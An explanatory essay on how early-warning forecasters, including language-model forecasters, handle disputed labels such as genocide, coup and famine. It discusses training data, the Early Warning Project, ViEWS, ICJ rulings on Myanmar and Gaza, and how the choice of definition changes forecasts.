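# Training AI to forecast genocide, coups, famine and other events whose definition is disputed

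## Forecasts, labels and the ways a label can be disputed

Governments, aid agencies and researchers have tried for decades to estimate, months or years ahead, where mass violence, a seizure of power or mass hunger is likely to begin. An early-warning system makes such estimates regularly. Some systems rely on expert opinion, and others use a statistical model, a language model or both. The models are trained on past cases that someone has labelled, for example as "coup" or "not a coup". Informed people disagree about which past events count as genocides, coups or famines, partly because they read the evidence differently and partly because using the word can have serious consequences. Two models trained on different people's lists will therefore give different probabilities for the same country, even if both calculate correctly.

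### How a forecaster is built

The builder first defines the target, the exact event, place and period whose probability the model should estimate, such as a coup attempt in a given country during the next calendar year. The builder then collects past cases. For country forecasts the usual unit is the country-year, so Mali in 2012 is one row of the table and Mali in 2013 is another. Each row holds facts that somebody could have known when the year began (such as income, population, type of government and earlier violence) and a label, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

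Fitting a model means finding the rule that best links the facts to the labels. A common choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the facts in a row, and the fitting procedure picks the constant a and the weights b₁, b₂ and so on that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Given this year's facts, the formula returns a probability p for next year. After that year ends, somebody checks whether the event occurred and scores the forecast, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

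With the standard fitting method, the average of the model's probabilities over the training rows exactly equals the share of rows labelled 1, so it depends on how the event is defined. Suppose the table covers 160 countries over 50 years, or 8,000 country-years. If one historian counts 80 events, the average probability is 1 per cent. If another uses a broader definition and counts 160 events in the same history, the average is 2 per cent. The model's weights change too. If the extra 80 cases mostly happened in countries at peace, the second model will rate peaceful countries as more dangerous than the first did. Later checks may not reveal these differences, because each historian will use the same definition as before. Both models can be well calibrated, meaning that each model's probabilities match how often the event occurs under its own definition.

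Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from a large body of text instead of a table. A forecaster built on one takes a question in words ("Will the army remove the president before 1 July?"), searches the news, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the best are usually specialised products from start-ups, which put a language model inside a forecasting harness, a program that guides the model through making a forecast. He estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind. Builders can also train a language model on old questions with known answers, and those answers are labels too.

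A language model can also learn a definition from its training text, without anyone attaching a label. That text includes newspaper reports, court judgments, government statements and many arguments among strangers, which use "genocide" in different senses. Unless the forecasting question specifies what counts as genocide, nobody can tell which sense the model's probability refers to.

### How good AI forecasters are now

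Figures from 2025 are already misleading. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest on the website Metaculus, where both people and programs forecast public events.

Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with automated ones, or bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals, as a team, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and a team of all 274 bot entrants lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

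The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, using its own benchmark, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, retracted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* his judgement of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that language models had not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, though it concedes the sample is small, and that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market overreacts. It also cited the "large margin" by which Metaculus's professionals had led the bots, which was a fair description of 2025 but not of 2026. The Metaculus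 series seems the best evidence, since the professionals and bots answered the same questions over several seasons, and it supports near-parity for the best bots.

A forecaster's raw success rate would be worthless, because anyone can reach 100 per cent by predicting that the sun will rise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that forecasters can only be ranked against each other. A ranking needs questions whose answers all the forecasters will accept. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and few people dispute what counts as a delivery.

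These results apply to clearly defined questions, which a good AI forecaster can now answer about as well as a very good human forecaster. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how this skill declines on less traditional questions, starting with conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Questions whose central word is disputed pose a different difficulty, because more skill can't help until someone has said what would count as a "yes".

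### Four disputes under one word

A dispute over whether an event was a genocide, a coup or a famine may be about any of four things, and each needs different treatment in a data set.

People may dispute a label because they disagree about the facts. Russia said the evidence of civilian killings at Bucha, a town near Kyiv, was staged, but United Nations investigators documented the unlawful killing of dozens of civilians there in 2022. Evidence can settle this kind of dispute, as it did in that case. Where no one has yet been able to collect the evidence, the label should be "unknown" rather than "no".

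People who dispute a label may agree on much of what happened and disagree about what the label means. According to the philosopher Paul Boghossian's *The Concept of Genocide*, the Turkish government does not deny that Armenians were deported and killed from 1915, but vehemently denies that this was genocide. Most scholars of genocide apply the label, and most historians put the dead at over one million. Turkey also contests the death toll and the purpose of the deportations, so the dispute is not only about the word. More counting would not settle the part that is, and a dataset builder does better to record the facts in one column and the verdict under each definition in another.

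People can also dispute who may decide whether a label applies. International courts have developed a precise and restrictive reading of genocide. In Global Challenges' *Genocide: the war of words*, the lawyer Paola Gaeta observes that the parallel discussion among historians and social scientists has not yet enriched the courts' own. A judge and a historian can therefore reach different findings about the same massacre, each correct by the standards of their profession, so a label should state who issued it.

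Finally, people may resist a word because of the consequences of using it. During the killing in Rwanda in the spring of 1994, US officials avoided calling it genocide. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May warned that a genocide finding could commit the government to "do something". When labels are compiled from official statements, official silence therefore doesn't establish that officials thought no genocide was taking place.

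Most real controversies involve several of these kinds of dispute at once. In *Genocide in Ukraine* (2022), the political scientist Scott Straus reviews the arguments over whether Russia's invasion is genocide. Those who say it is cite Vladimir Putin's remarks that Ukraine is not a real nation and editorials in pro-government media, which they take as signs of an intent to destroy Ukrainians as a people. They add that the legal definition is broader than the popular one, since some of the acts it lists involve no killing. Many legal experts prefer to put less emphasis on the word, because intent is hard to prove during a war and the law does not rank genocide above crimes against humanity. Politicians on both sides, including Putin, have used the term because it makes an opponent look as bad as possible. Straus sees merit in each of the scholarly arguments and does not expect any of them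 to win. He recommends that people expect others to use the word differently and make their own usage as clear as they can.

### Whether the three words are essentially contested or only vague

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over how to use certain concepts never end, although the parties support their positions with respectable arguments. He illustrated this kind of dispute with a painting. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils agree about how to use the words, and one of them is simply wrong about the paint, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art have no such agreement about how to use the term.

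His illustration was an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champions for that reason. They are still arguing about the same game, because every team developed its style by imitating the same admired predecessor.

Gallie drew seven conditions from this. The concept must appraise something, in his version a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept. The last two conditions exclude mere confusion, in which people use one word for two separate ideas. All users must accept the authority of a common exemplar, and it must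 be plausible that their rivalry helps to maintain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, warns against reading "essentially contested" as "very, very contested" and treating that as a reason to avoid the concept.

Vagueness is a less serious problem. "Tall" has no sharp lower limit, but a committee can set one at 1.85 metres and nobody will object that it has misunderstood what "tall" means.

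Genocide comes close to fitting Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts. It is a term of condemnation, whereas all his examples are terms of praise, but later commentators have accepted condemnation as a form of appraisal, and his argument does not seem to need the restriction to praise. People can also give different weight to different parts of the concept. According to the University of Sussex's *Understanding genocide*, Raphael Lemkin, who proposed the term in 1944, meant a comprehensive attack on a people's existence, including its social networks and way of life, and the United Nations convention of 1948 began to narrow the meaning towards physical and biological destruction. The Holocaust is the shared exemplar. Genocide may not meet Gallie's condition that rivalry between uses be fruitful, since it is hard to see what trading accusations of genocide improves. Gallie had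 the same worry about democracy, where he thought competing uses might only inflame conflict.

Boghossian instead blames the definition of genocide. He thinks the accusation is in a sense justified in most of the contested cases, but the verdict is hollow because the definition behind it has deep flaws. If he is right, someone might in principle repair the definition, but if Straus is right that disagreement is "baked into" the concept, people would dispute the repaired definition too. Anyone building a forecaster has to state a definition on either view, and the record since 1948 gives little reason to think that a better one would end the dispute.

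"Coup" fits Gallie's account less well. Many disputes over the word are about where to draw the line, such as whether soldiers forced a resignation or only welcomed it, whether a failed attempt counts, and whether the army has to take part. Written coding rules can deal with these, as they can with "tall". But supporters of a takeover often say that the ousted government had lost its right to rule and that the people had taken power back. That dispute is about democratic legitimacy, the kind of concept Gallie was describing.

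Famine is the poorest fit for the category of events whose definition is disputed. The word is vague in ordinary speech, since no obvious number of deaths separates hunger from famine. But the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the five-phase scale that aid agencies and many governments use, removes much of the vagueness with numerical thresholds. Disputes continue, mostly over facts (whether anyone managed to count the dead) and authority (whether a government can refuse the finding).

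### What hangs on the words

States that join the Genocide Convention commit to preventing and punishing genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled in Bosnia's case against Serbia that the duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A published forecast of high risk may therefore matter legally, because it is a reason to think that a government should have known. It is less clear how much the duty affects what governments do. In September 2004 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur, but in the same testimony he said that the finding required no new action.

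Labeling an event a coup has a more automatic consequence, at least in law. For about four decades, the US Congress has attached a clause to its foreign-aid budgets that cuts off most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. In practice, the cut takes effect only after the executive decides that a coup has occurred. When the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, about $1.3 billion a year in military aid was at stake. The Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether the removal was a coup, and it declined to. After soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, the US did not formally find that a coup had occurred until October.

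No comparable law obliges anyone to pay when the IPC classifies a famine, but the classification draws donors' attention. Forecasters had warned about Somalia for many months before the United Nations declared famine there in July 2011, and donors gave on a large scale only after the declaration, when a great many people had already died.

These stakes also bias the data, because officials withhold a label when using it would have consequences they want to avoid. Errors from labels missing at random would more or less average out in comparisons between countries, given enough cases, but these gaps can create a false correlation. Suppose a builder trains a model on US government findings and includes American military aid among the predictors. Egypt in 2013 would be recorded as a heavily funded country with no coup. With a few more such cases, the model will associate military aid with a lower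 risk of coups, even though the aid was the reason the label was withheld.

### Where a definition enters the work

A definition can alter a forecast, or a reader's understanding of it, at eight points:

1. The choice of target. A builder worried about atrocities can forecast genocide, mass killing above some threshold, or simply the number of deaths.
2. The grounds for that choice, which may turn out to include judgements of value as well as of fact.
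3. The record of past events. Researchers who compile lists of coups do not all list the same ones.
4. Reliance on an official classification, as with famine, where the builder takes over another body's definition along with its gaps and delays.
5. Labelling by language model, which can bring in usages that nobody chose.
6. The wording of forecast questions, and the decisions of the people or programs that settle them.
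7. Training and scoring, once two definitions supply two sets of right answers.
8. The answer to the user, who sees a probability and a familiar word and may not know that anyone disputes what the word covers.

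## Choosing the event to forecast: genocide, mass killing or deaths

Genocide is probably what most users of an atrocity warning have in mind, but it is the hardest of the three to label. Deaths are the easiest, though a forecast of 1,000 deaths doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Mass killing is a compromise between the two. The choice of event can change a country's estimated risk by a factor of ten or more.

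### Genocide and the proof of intent

Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide consists of an act and an intent. The act must be one of these:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

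The perpetrator must also intend "to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The Convention sets no minimum number of deaths. It does not protect political groups, so a government that kills a million people purely for their politics has not legally committed genocide, although it has committed crimes against humanity (widespread or systematic attacks on civilians).

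Intent is rarely visible from outside, unlike a burned village, which satellites can photograph, or bodies, which hospitals can count. Few leaders write down a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer one from a pattern of conduct, and many of the victims are dead by the time that pattern is clear.

The case of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, shows how long a court finding of genocide can take. In August 2017, after insurgents attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in Rakhine State. The US government declared in 2022 that the army had committed genocide (Bragg, 2026, *Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court*). The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, reached the same finding on 19 November 2026, by nine votes to six. The Court accepted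 evidence that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya (ABC News, 2026, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*). Anyone who labels past events by the Court's findings would have had to leave Myanmar in 2017 unlabelled for nine years.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered four kinds of evidence of intent: the general context, including discriminatory laws and hate speech; the selective targeting of Rohingya villages; acts that attacked the foundations of the group, such as sexual violence and violence against children; and how systematic and extensive the conduct was. The judges then asked whether an intent to destroy the group was the only reasonable inference. The majority rejected Myanmar's explanation that it was fighting insurgents.

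The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious abuses, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each also a reasonable explanation, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that the judges agreed on the law, under which genocidal intent may exist alongside other aims, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. Fifteen judges applying the same test to the same record split 9–6, which suggests that two careful coders, each working alone a few months after a massacre, will often reach different answers.

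AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes it hard to tell genocide from crimes against humanity or from ethnic cleansing, the forced removal of an ethnic group from a territory. In Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers ‘blueprint’ for South Africa’s case against Israel* (2026), Michael Becker, a former ICJ legal officer, welcomes the Court's clarification that destroying a group can include acts that compromise its ability to go on existing as a group, as well as the physical destruction of its members. On either view, a model builder who labelled past cases under a narrower reading of the Convention now has reason to recheck those labelled as not genocide.

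### Too few cases to learn from

Court findings also provide almost no training examples. Before the Myanmar ruling, the ICJ had decided only two genocide cases, as Amos (2026) notes in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*. The judges cleared Serbia in 2007 of committing genocide at Srebrenica, though they held it responsible for not preventing the massacre, and in 2015 they rejected the genocide claims Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other. Tribunals have convicted individuals of genocide in Rwanda and Bosnia, but a model trained to forecast ICJ findings against states would have only one positive example.

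Statistical work has therefore relied on scholars' lists, above all the one begun by the political scientist Barbara Harff. She widened the category to include politicide, the killing of people for their political opposition or affiliation. Her definition covers sustained policies by a government, or by either side in a civil war, intended to destroy all or part of a communal or political group. Even with this wider category, she found only 36 cases worldwide between 1955 and 1997.

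Harff partly addressed the shortage by narrowing the comparison. She took 126 internal wars and regime collapses and asked what distinguished the 35 during which genocide or politicide began. Her six-factor model classified 74 per cent of the cases correctly. That is only slightly better than predicting "no genocide" every time, which would have been right in 72 per cent of cases but missed every genocide. Because the study covers only internal wars and regime collapses, the model can help a government considering a civil war that has already begun, but it doesn't give the risk for a country at peace.

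Her data still needed a rule for intent. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Political Instability Task Force, the research group that maintains the list, infers intent from results. Coders treat intent as established when violence against a group lasts longer than six months and kills a "substantial portion" of it. Read strictly, this rule would exclude Rwanda, which is on the list, because most of the killing there took about 100 days.

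A worse problem for forecasting is that the rule leaves out attempts that somebody stopped. Butcher and colleagues suggest East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as possible examples. If peacekeepers prevented a genocide there, the conditions beforehand were dangerous, but the model is trained to treat them as safe. It will then tend to underestimate the risk in similar places. The task force also doesn't publish the death tolls and group sizes behind its decisions, so outsiders can't reproduce those decisions.

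### Mass killing and the Early Warning Project

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked the world's countries every year since 2014 by their risk of the onset of an "intrastate mass killing". The project defines this as a case in which the deliberate actions of a specific armed group in a country kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians there within a year, and the armed group targeted those civilians as members of a particular group.

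Under this definition, the armed group can be an army, a militia or a rebel force. "Deliberate" covers shooting, but also forced starvation, forced relocation and the destruction of medical supplies if the perpetrators were trying to coerce civilians and could reasonably have expected widespread death. The victims' group can be ethnic, religious, political or economic, or simply the residents of certain villages, as long as the killers appear to see them as a group. The definition therefore still requires a judgement about what the perpetrators were thinking, but an easier one, because nobody has to prove that they wanted to destroy the group.

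The Early Warning Project gives two reasons for not forecasting genocide. The first is that there are too few cases to train a model on. This reason is strong, because under an old rule of thumb in statistics, a logistic regression needs about ten events for every variable. Harff's 36 cases would therefore allow three or four variables, and the project wants to consider more than 30. The second reason is political. The project says that its expertise is technical and that it can warn more effectively if it stays out of arguments over which cases deserve the word "genocide". The term "mass killing" provokes less anger and has fewer legal implications.

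A drawback of forecasting mass killing instead of genocide is that a government told of a 7 per cent risk of mass killing can more easily say that nobody warned it of genocide. This matters because a warning of genocide is useful partly for its ability to trigger a state's duty to prevent it. The project reduces the problem somewhat by stating that virtually all genocides include a mass killing under its definition, so a high estimate is at least a reason to ask about genocide.

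#### How the model works

The Early Warning Project builds a table of country-years going back to 1960. Its 2025–26 handout, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, lists inputs that include population, infant mortality, changes in income per person, ethnic diversity, battle deaths, bans on political parties, freedom of religion, political killings and earlier mass killings. The model also uses whether a country has had a coup attempt in the past five years, which the project takes from a published list of coups. A forecast of one disputed category can therefore depend on someone's labels for another. In the 2024–25 assessment, a recent coup was among the main reasons for the high estimates for Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Burkina Faso.

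With more than 30 inputs and few events, ordinary logistic regression would find patterns that are only coincidences. The project therefore uses a version called the elastic net, which chooses the constant and the weights bⱼ to minimise

−log L + λ [ α Σ|bⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ bⱼ² ]

L is the probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, so the first term falls as the fit improves. The rest is a penalty for large weights. The builder sets its overall strength, λ, usually by testing several values on data held back from the fitting. The sum of absolute values pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero, which removes them from the model. The sum of squares keeps correlated inputs from getting very different weights. The inputs that remain help predict mass killing but do not necessarily cause it. For example, refusal to accept a certain human-rights protocol predicts mass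 killing in this model, but the project warns that getting a country to accept it would not necessarily make anyone safer.

#### What the forecasts say

The 2025–26 assessment ranks 168 countries, with Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire reports that India's estimated risk of a new mass killing before the end of 2026 was 7.5 per cent, the highest for any country without one already under way. India's size probably contributes, because large countries have had more mass killings in the past. The threshold of 1,000 deaths also raises the risk for large countries, since it is fewer than one in a million Indians but one in 500 people in the smallest countries the project covers.

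Even 7.5 per cent is high for an event this rare. One or two countries have a new mass killing in an average year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). In tests on years later than its training data, the model's top 30 countries included about two-thirds of those that went on to have one. Picking 30 countries at random would catch fewer than one in five, so the model is useful. But in any one year about 28 or 29 of the 30 will have no new mass killing, and a government that wants to act has to decide how many of the 30 to treat as urgent.

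The project's figures also raise doubt about its model's probabilities, as distinct from its ranking. The project reports that 1.4 per cent of countries have a new mass killing in an average year, and that its model's average risk over two years is 1.6 per cent. It treats these figures as similar, although they cover different lengths of time. Across 168 countries, the historical rate would produce about 4.7 new mass killings in two years, while the model's average would produce only about 2.7.

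A country's rank can change for reasons that have little to do with events there. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 assessments because of minor adjustments to the model, although its data had hardly changed. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th, and one main reason was that the project had newly classified killings by Islamist groups there since 2019 as a mass killing.

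Users can also misread what the estimates measure. The project forecasts onsets, so Myanmar ranks first for the chance that a new perpetrator will emerge or that an existing one will turn on a new group. The estimate does not cover the chance that the killings already under way there will get worse.

### Recording intent as a separate fact

Butcher and colleagues tried to keep the question of intent without having to settle it in a single yes-or-no label. Their Targeted Mass Killing data contain 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017. An episode enters the data when all of the following hold:

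1. An organised armed actor killed at least 25 civilians in a year.
2. It targeted them deliberately.
3. The killing fell disproportionately on a political, ethnic or religious group.
4. The aim was to reduce the group's numbers substantially, to expel it or to affect its political activity.

Coders then record the severity and the perpetrator's level of intent for each year. Users can include only cases with an intent to destroy if they want just genocides, or also include cases with an intent to intimidate if they want a broader category. The coders also publish a "data diary" for each case so that others can check their decision.

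The low threshold brings in campaigns that were cut short, which Harff's list omits. Recording intent by year also lets a forecaster study escalation. In Ethiopia, for example, the military junta began executing its opponents in 1976, but only in 1977 did a leader publicly threaten to kill a thousand people for each revolutionary killed, and the killings grew. The intent conditions exclude many cases. Butcher and colleagues accepted only 28 per cent of the cases in a broader dataset on violence against civilians.

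This seems the best way for a model builder to prepare a record, because it separates facts that other data sets combine. But intent is still hard to observe. Coders rating 1977 can read documents and testimony that nobody had at the time. If the model needs this year's level of intent as an input, a coder has to guess it from much less evidence.

### Forecasting deaths

The other option is to forecast how many people will die, regardless of intent or the victims' identity. The best-known public system that does this is ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead, for each country and for small squares of territory in Africa and the Middle East.

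ViEWS is trained on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records the date, place and estimated deaths of individual violent events. In simplified terms, the researchers built the country forecasts in the fatality model introduced in 2022 by pairing each country's facts in one month (recent deaths, type of government, population and so on) with the deaths recorded there a set number of months later, such as six. They fitted several machine-learning models to the pairs for each interval and combined the models' forecasts.

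Because a few wars account for most deaths, the models predict ln(1 + deaths) instead of deaths. This stops the largest wars from dominating the fit, but it also lowers the forecast when the outcome is very uncertain. If a country is equally likely to have no deaths or 9,999, the average is about 5,000 deaths, but the average of the logarithms is 4.6, which converts back to only 99. Håvard Hegre, who leads ViEWS, told PRIO that the ViEWS forecasts are best estimates, "not certainties". For a country close to war, the single number can be a poor guide to the worst case.

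#### What UCDP and ACLED count

Death counts are not entirely neutral, because the two main sources follow different rules. UCDP sorts deadly events into fighting that involves a state, fighting between other organised groups, and "one-sided violence", in which a government or organised group kills civilians. It generally includes a conflict or perpetrator only if the violence reaches 25 deaths in a calendar year, and a non-state group normally has to have a name. UCDP leaves killings in prisons out of its one-sided category.

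ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) sets no minimum number of deaths, so it includes riots, protests and attacks in which nobody died. It also records attacks by mobs and unidentified gunmen. If unknown men kill eight farmers in a village, ACLED will record the attack and UCDP usually won't. A model trained on one source will therefore look badly wrong when checked against the other, especially in countries where gangs and unnamed militias do much of the killing.

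Both sources count deaths from violence and leave out deaths from hunger or disease that the violence caused. Both also depend on reports. ACLED had recorded nearly 7,000 civilian deaths in Sudan's civil war by October 2024, when the Early Warning Project noted that estimates ranged widely. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that violence had killed about 26,000 people, including fighters, in Khartoum State alone by June of that year.

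The main ViEWS forecasts are also limited to deaths in conflicts between a state and an armed opponent. When a government massacres unarmed people, UCDP generally classifies the deaths as one-sided violence, which these forecasts exclude. A builder who used the main ViEWS number to forecast atrocities could therefore see a low figure for a country where the army was about to kill an unarmed minority.

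### What each target leaves out

The invented cases in the table below show the differences most clearly. "If intended" means that the event counts only if the perpetrators meant to destroy the group at least in part.

| Event | Genocide in law | Mass killing | Targeted mass killing | Deaths from violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An army shoots 5,000 supporters of a banned party in their villages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
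| An invading army kills 5,000 villagers for their ethnicity | If intended | No | Yes | Yes |
| A government starves 5,000 people in a besieged minority district | If intended | Yes | No | No |
| Shells kill 5,000 civilians during a battle for a city, with no group targeted | No | No | No | Yes |
| A militia kills 200 members of a minority before peacekeepers arrive | If intended | No | Yes | Yes |

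The starvation case is the most serious challenge to the view that counting deaths is the objective option. Butcher and colleagues and both event data sets require direct violence, so the count omits all 5,000 victims. The battle for a city has the opposite problem, since the count includes every civilian killed but doesn't show that they weren't singled out.

Haiti shows the effect of the group condition. Gangs have killed many civilians there, yet the country ranked only 96th in the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 assessment. The project notes that the armed groups act independently and have not systematically targeted a specific group of civilians. A forecast of deaths would be more useful to a resident of Port-au-Prince who wants to know how dangerous the city will be next year.

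### Ukraine and Gaza

The Early Warning Project's definition covers only "intrastate" mass killing, so it excludes killings in the two wars people now argue about most. It excludes Russia's deliberate killing of civilians in Ukraine, Hamas's killing of civilians in Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel's killing of civilians in Gaza. It also excludes killings by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. The only exception is that it includes killings by a foreign force that coordinates them closely with the government of the victims' country.

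The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* gives a practical reason for excluding killings in invasions and wars between states. These conflicts have been so rare since 1945 that a model would have little to learn from. The project denies that the exclusion is a judgement about the moral importance of such killings, though critics of supposedly neutral definitions would say that any such choice reflects values. It said it might reconsider if wars between states became more common. The case for doing so has been stronger since 2022, but the 2025–26 assessment keeps the restriction.

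The statistical argument is reasonable, but the resulting ranking is easy to misread. Russia's rank of 22nd in the 2025–26 list reflects the risk of a new mass killing inside Russia and excludes anything Russian forces may do in Ukraine. UCDP and ACLED, by contrast, record violent deaths in Ukraine and Gaza whichever side caused them.

No court is about to rule on whether Russia has committed genocide, either. Ukraine has a case against Russia at the ICJ, but it concerns Russia's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide in its eastern regions, which Russia used to justify the invasion. In 2024 the Court limited the case to whether Ukraine had committed genocide there. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Transferring children can be an act of genocide under the Genocide Convention,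 but the warrant is for war crimes.

#### The dispute over Gaza

Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters in its figures, says more than 70,000 Palestinians were killed in the war that followed.

South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the ICJ in December 2023. Amnesty International agrees, and in *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026) it urged other governments to make Israel comply with the Court's orders. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, shortly after the International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution with the same conclusion. People who hold this view point to the scale of the killing, the destruction of homes and hospitals, the restrictions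 on food and water, and statements by Israeli leaders that they read as evidence of intent.

Israel denies the charge, says its campaign is aimed at Hamas and, according to The Citizen, calls the case "propaganda". The US and German governments have also rejected the accusation, as have some historians, including Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf. They argue that the purpose was to defeat an armed enemy that fights from among civilians, and that evacuation warnings and aid deliveries are hard to reconcile with a wish to destroy a people. Britain's government took a narrower position in September 2025, saying it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent. Both sides accept that a very large number of Palestinians have died. They disagree chiefly about whether the pattern of killing and deprivation can be explained without an intent to destroy the group, the question that also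 divided the judges over Myanmar.

The International Court of Justice has not ruled on whether genocide has occurred in Gaza. It has issued three binding orders meant to protect Palestinians while the case continues, and South Africa says Israel has not complied, according to Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026). These orders are not findings of genocide. Israel filed its written defence in March 2026. South Africa's reply is due by 22 November 2027 and Israel's response by 22 May 2029, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*. The Jerusalem Post expects no further hearings before late 2029.

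A second Gaza case may end without a ruling on genocide. Nicaragua has accused Germany of "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel, and Germany told the judges in September 2026 that they had no jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

*Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (Deutsch and van den Berg, 2026) reports legal experts' view that the Myanmar ruling helps South Africa's case against Israel because it established that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, agrees that the case is now considerably stronger legally, but thinks political considerations may make the Court more cautious. Becker warns that the facts of the two cases differ significantly, including Hamas's strength and tactics.

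A data set of court findings should list Gaza as "pending", because a "no" would treat the lack of a ruling so far as evidence about Israel's conduct. A data set based on the conclusions of human-rights organisations or UN investigators can record "yes" and name whoever reached that conclusion. One that records governments' positions will contain conflicting entries. A chatbot that answers questions about Gaza has to convey this disagreement in a few sentences.

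### One country, different probabilities

Suppose that an invented country, Kestria, has a rebellion in a region where an ethnic minority lives, and a hostile neighbour. A forecaster considers what might happen there next year and arrives at these chances, which for simplicity do not overlap:

| Event in Kestria next year | Chance | At least 1,000 civilian deaths from violence | Mass killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
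| The army kills at least 1,000 members of the minority | 5.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Shelling and crossfire kill at least 1,000 civilians, with no group targeted | 3.6% | Yes | No |
| The neighbour invades and its army kills at least 1,000 civilians | 3.0% | Yes | No |
| The army starves at least 1,000 people in a besieged minority district, with few violent deaths | 0.6% | No | Yes |

The chance of 1,000 civilian deaths from violence is 5.4 + 3.6 + 3.0, or 12 per cent. The chance of a mass killing is 5.4 + 0.6, or 6 per cent. The siege counts as a mass killing but not as 1,000 civilian deaths from violence, so the second category is not a subset of the first.

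A court finding of genocide needs several more steps. Suppose one in five of the mass killings and one in ten of the invasions would meet the legal definition. That gives 1.2 + 0.3, or 1.5 per cent. Suppose also that one in four of these cases reaches a court with jurisdiction, since many states don't accept the ICJ's authority over genocide claims, and that the court finds the intent proved half the time. The probability is then 1.5 × ¼ × ½, or about 0.2 per cent, and the finding might come ten years later. The probability of a court finding within the same year is practically zero.

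All these numbers describe the same beliefs about Kestria. A newspaper that reported the first as "a 12 per cent risk of genocide" would overstate the chance of a court finding of genocide by a factor of about sixty. Reporting only the last could lead readers to think that Kestria's minority was safe.

News can also change the forecast for one target but not another. If the neighbour moves troops to the border and the forecaster raises the estimated chance of a deadly invasion from 3 to 10 per cent, the forecast for 1,000 civilian deaths rises from 12 to 19 per cent, while the forecast for an intrastate mass killing stays at 6 per cent. An aid agency deciding where to send surgical supplies would want the forecast of civilian deaths, which reflects the higher risk of invasion.

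## Whether choosing a definition is a value judgement

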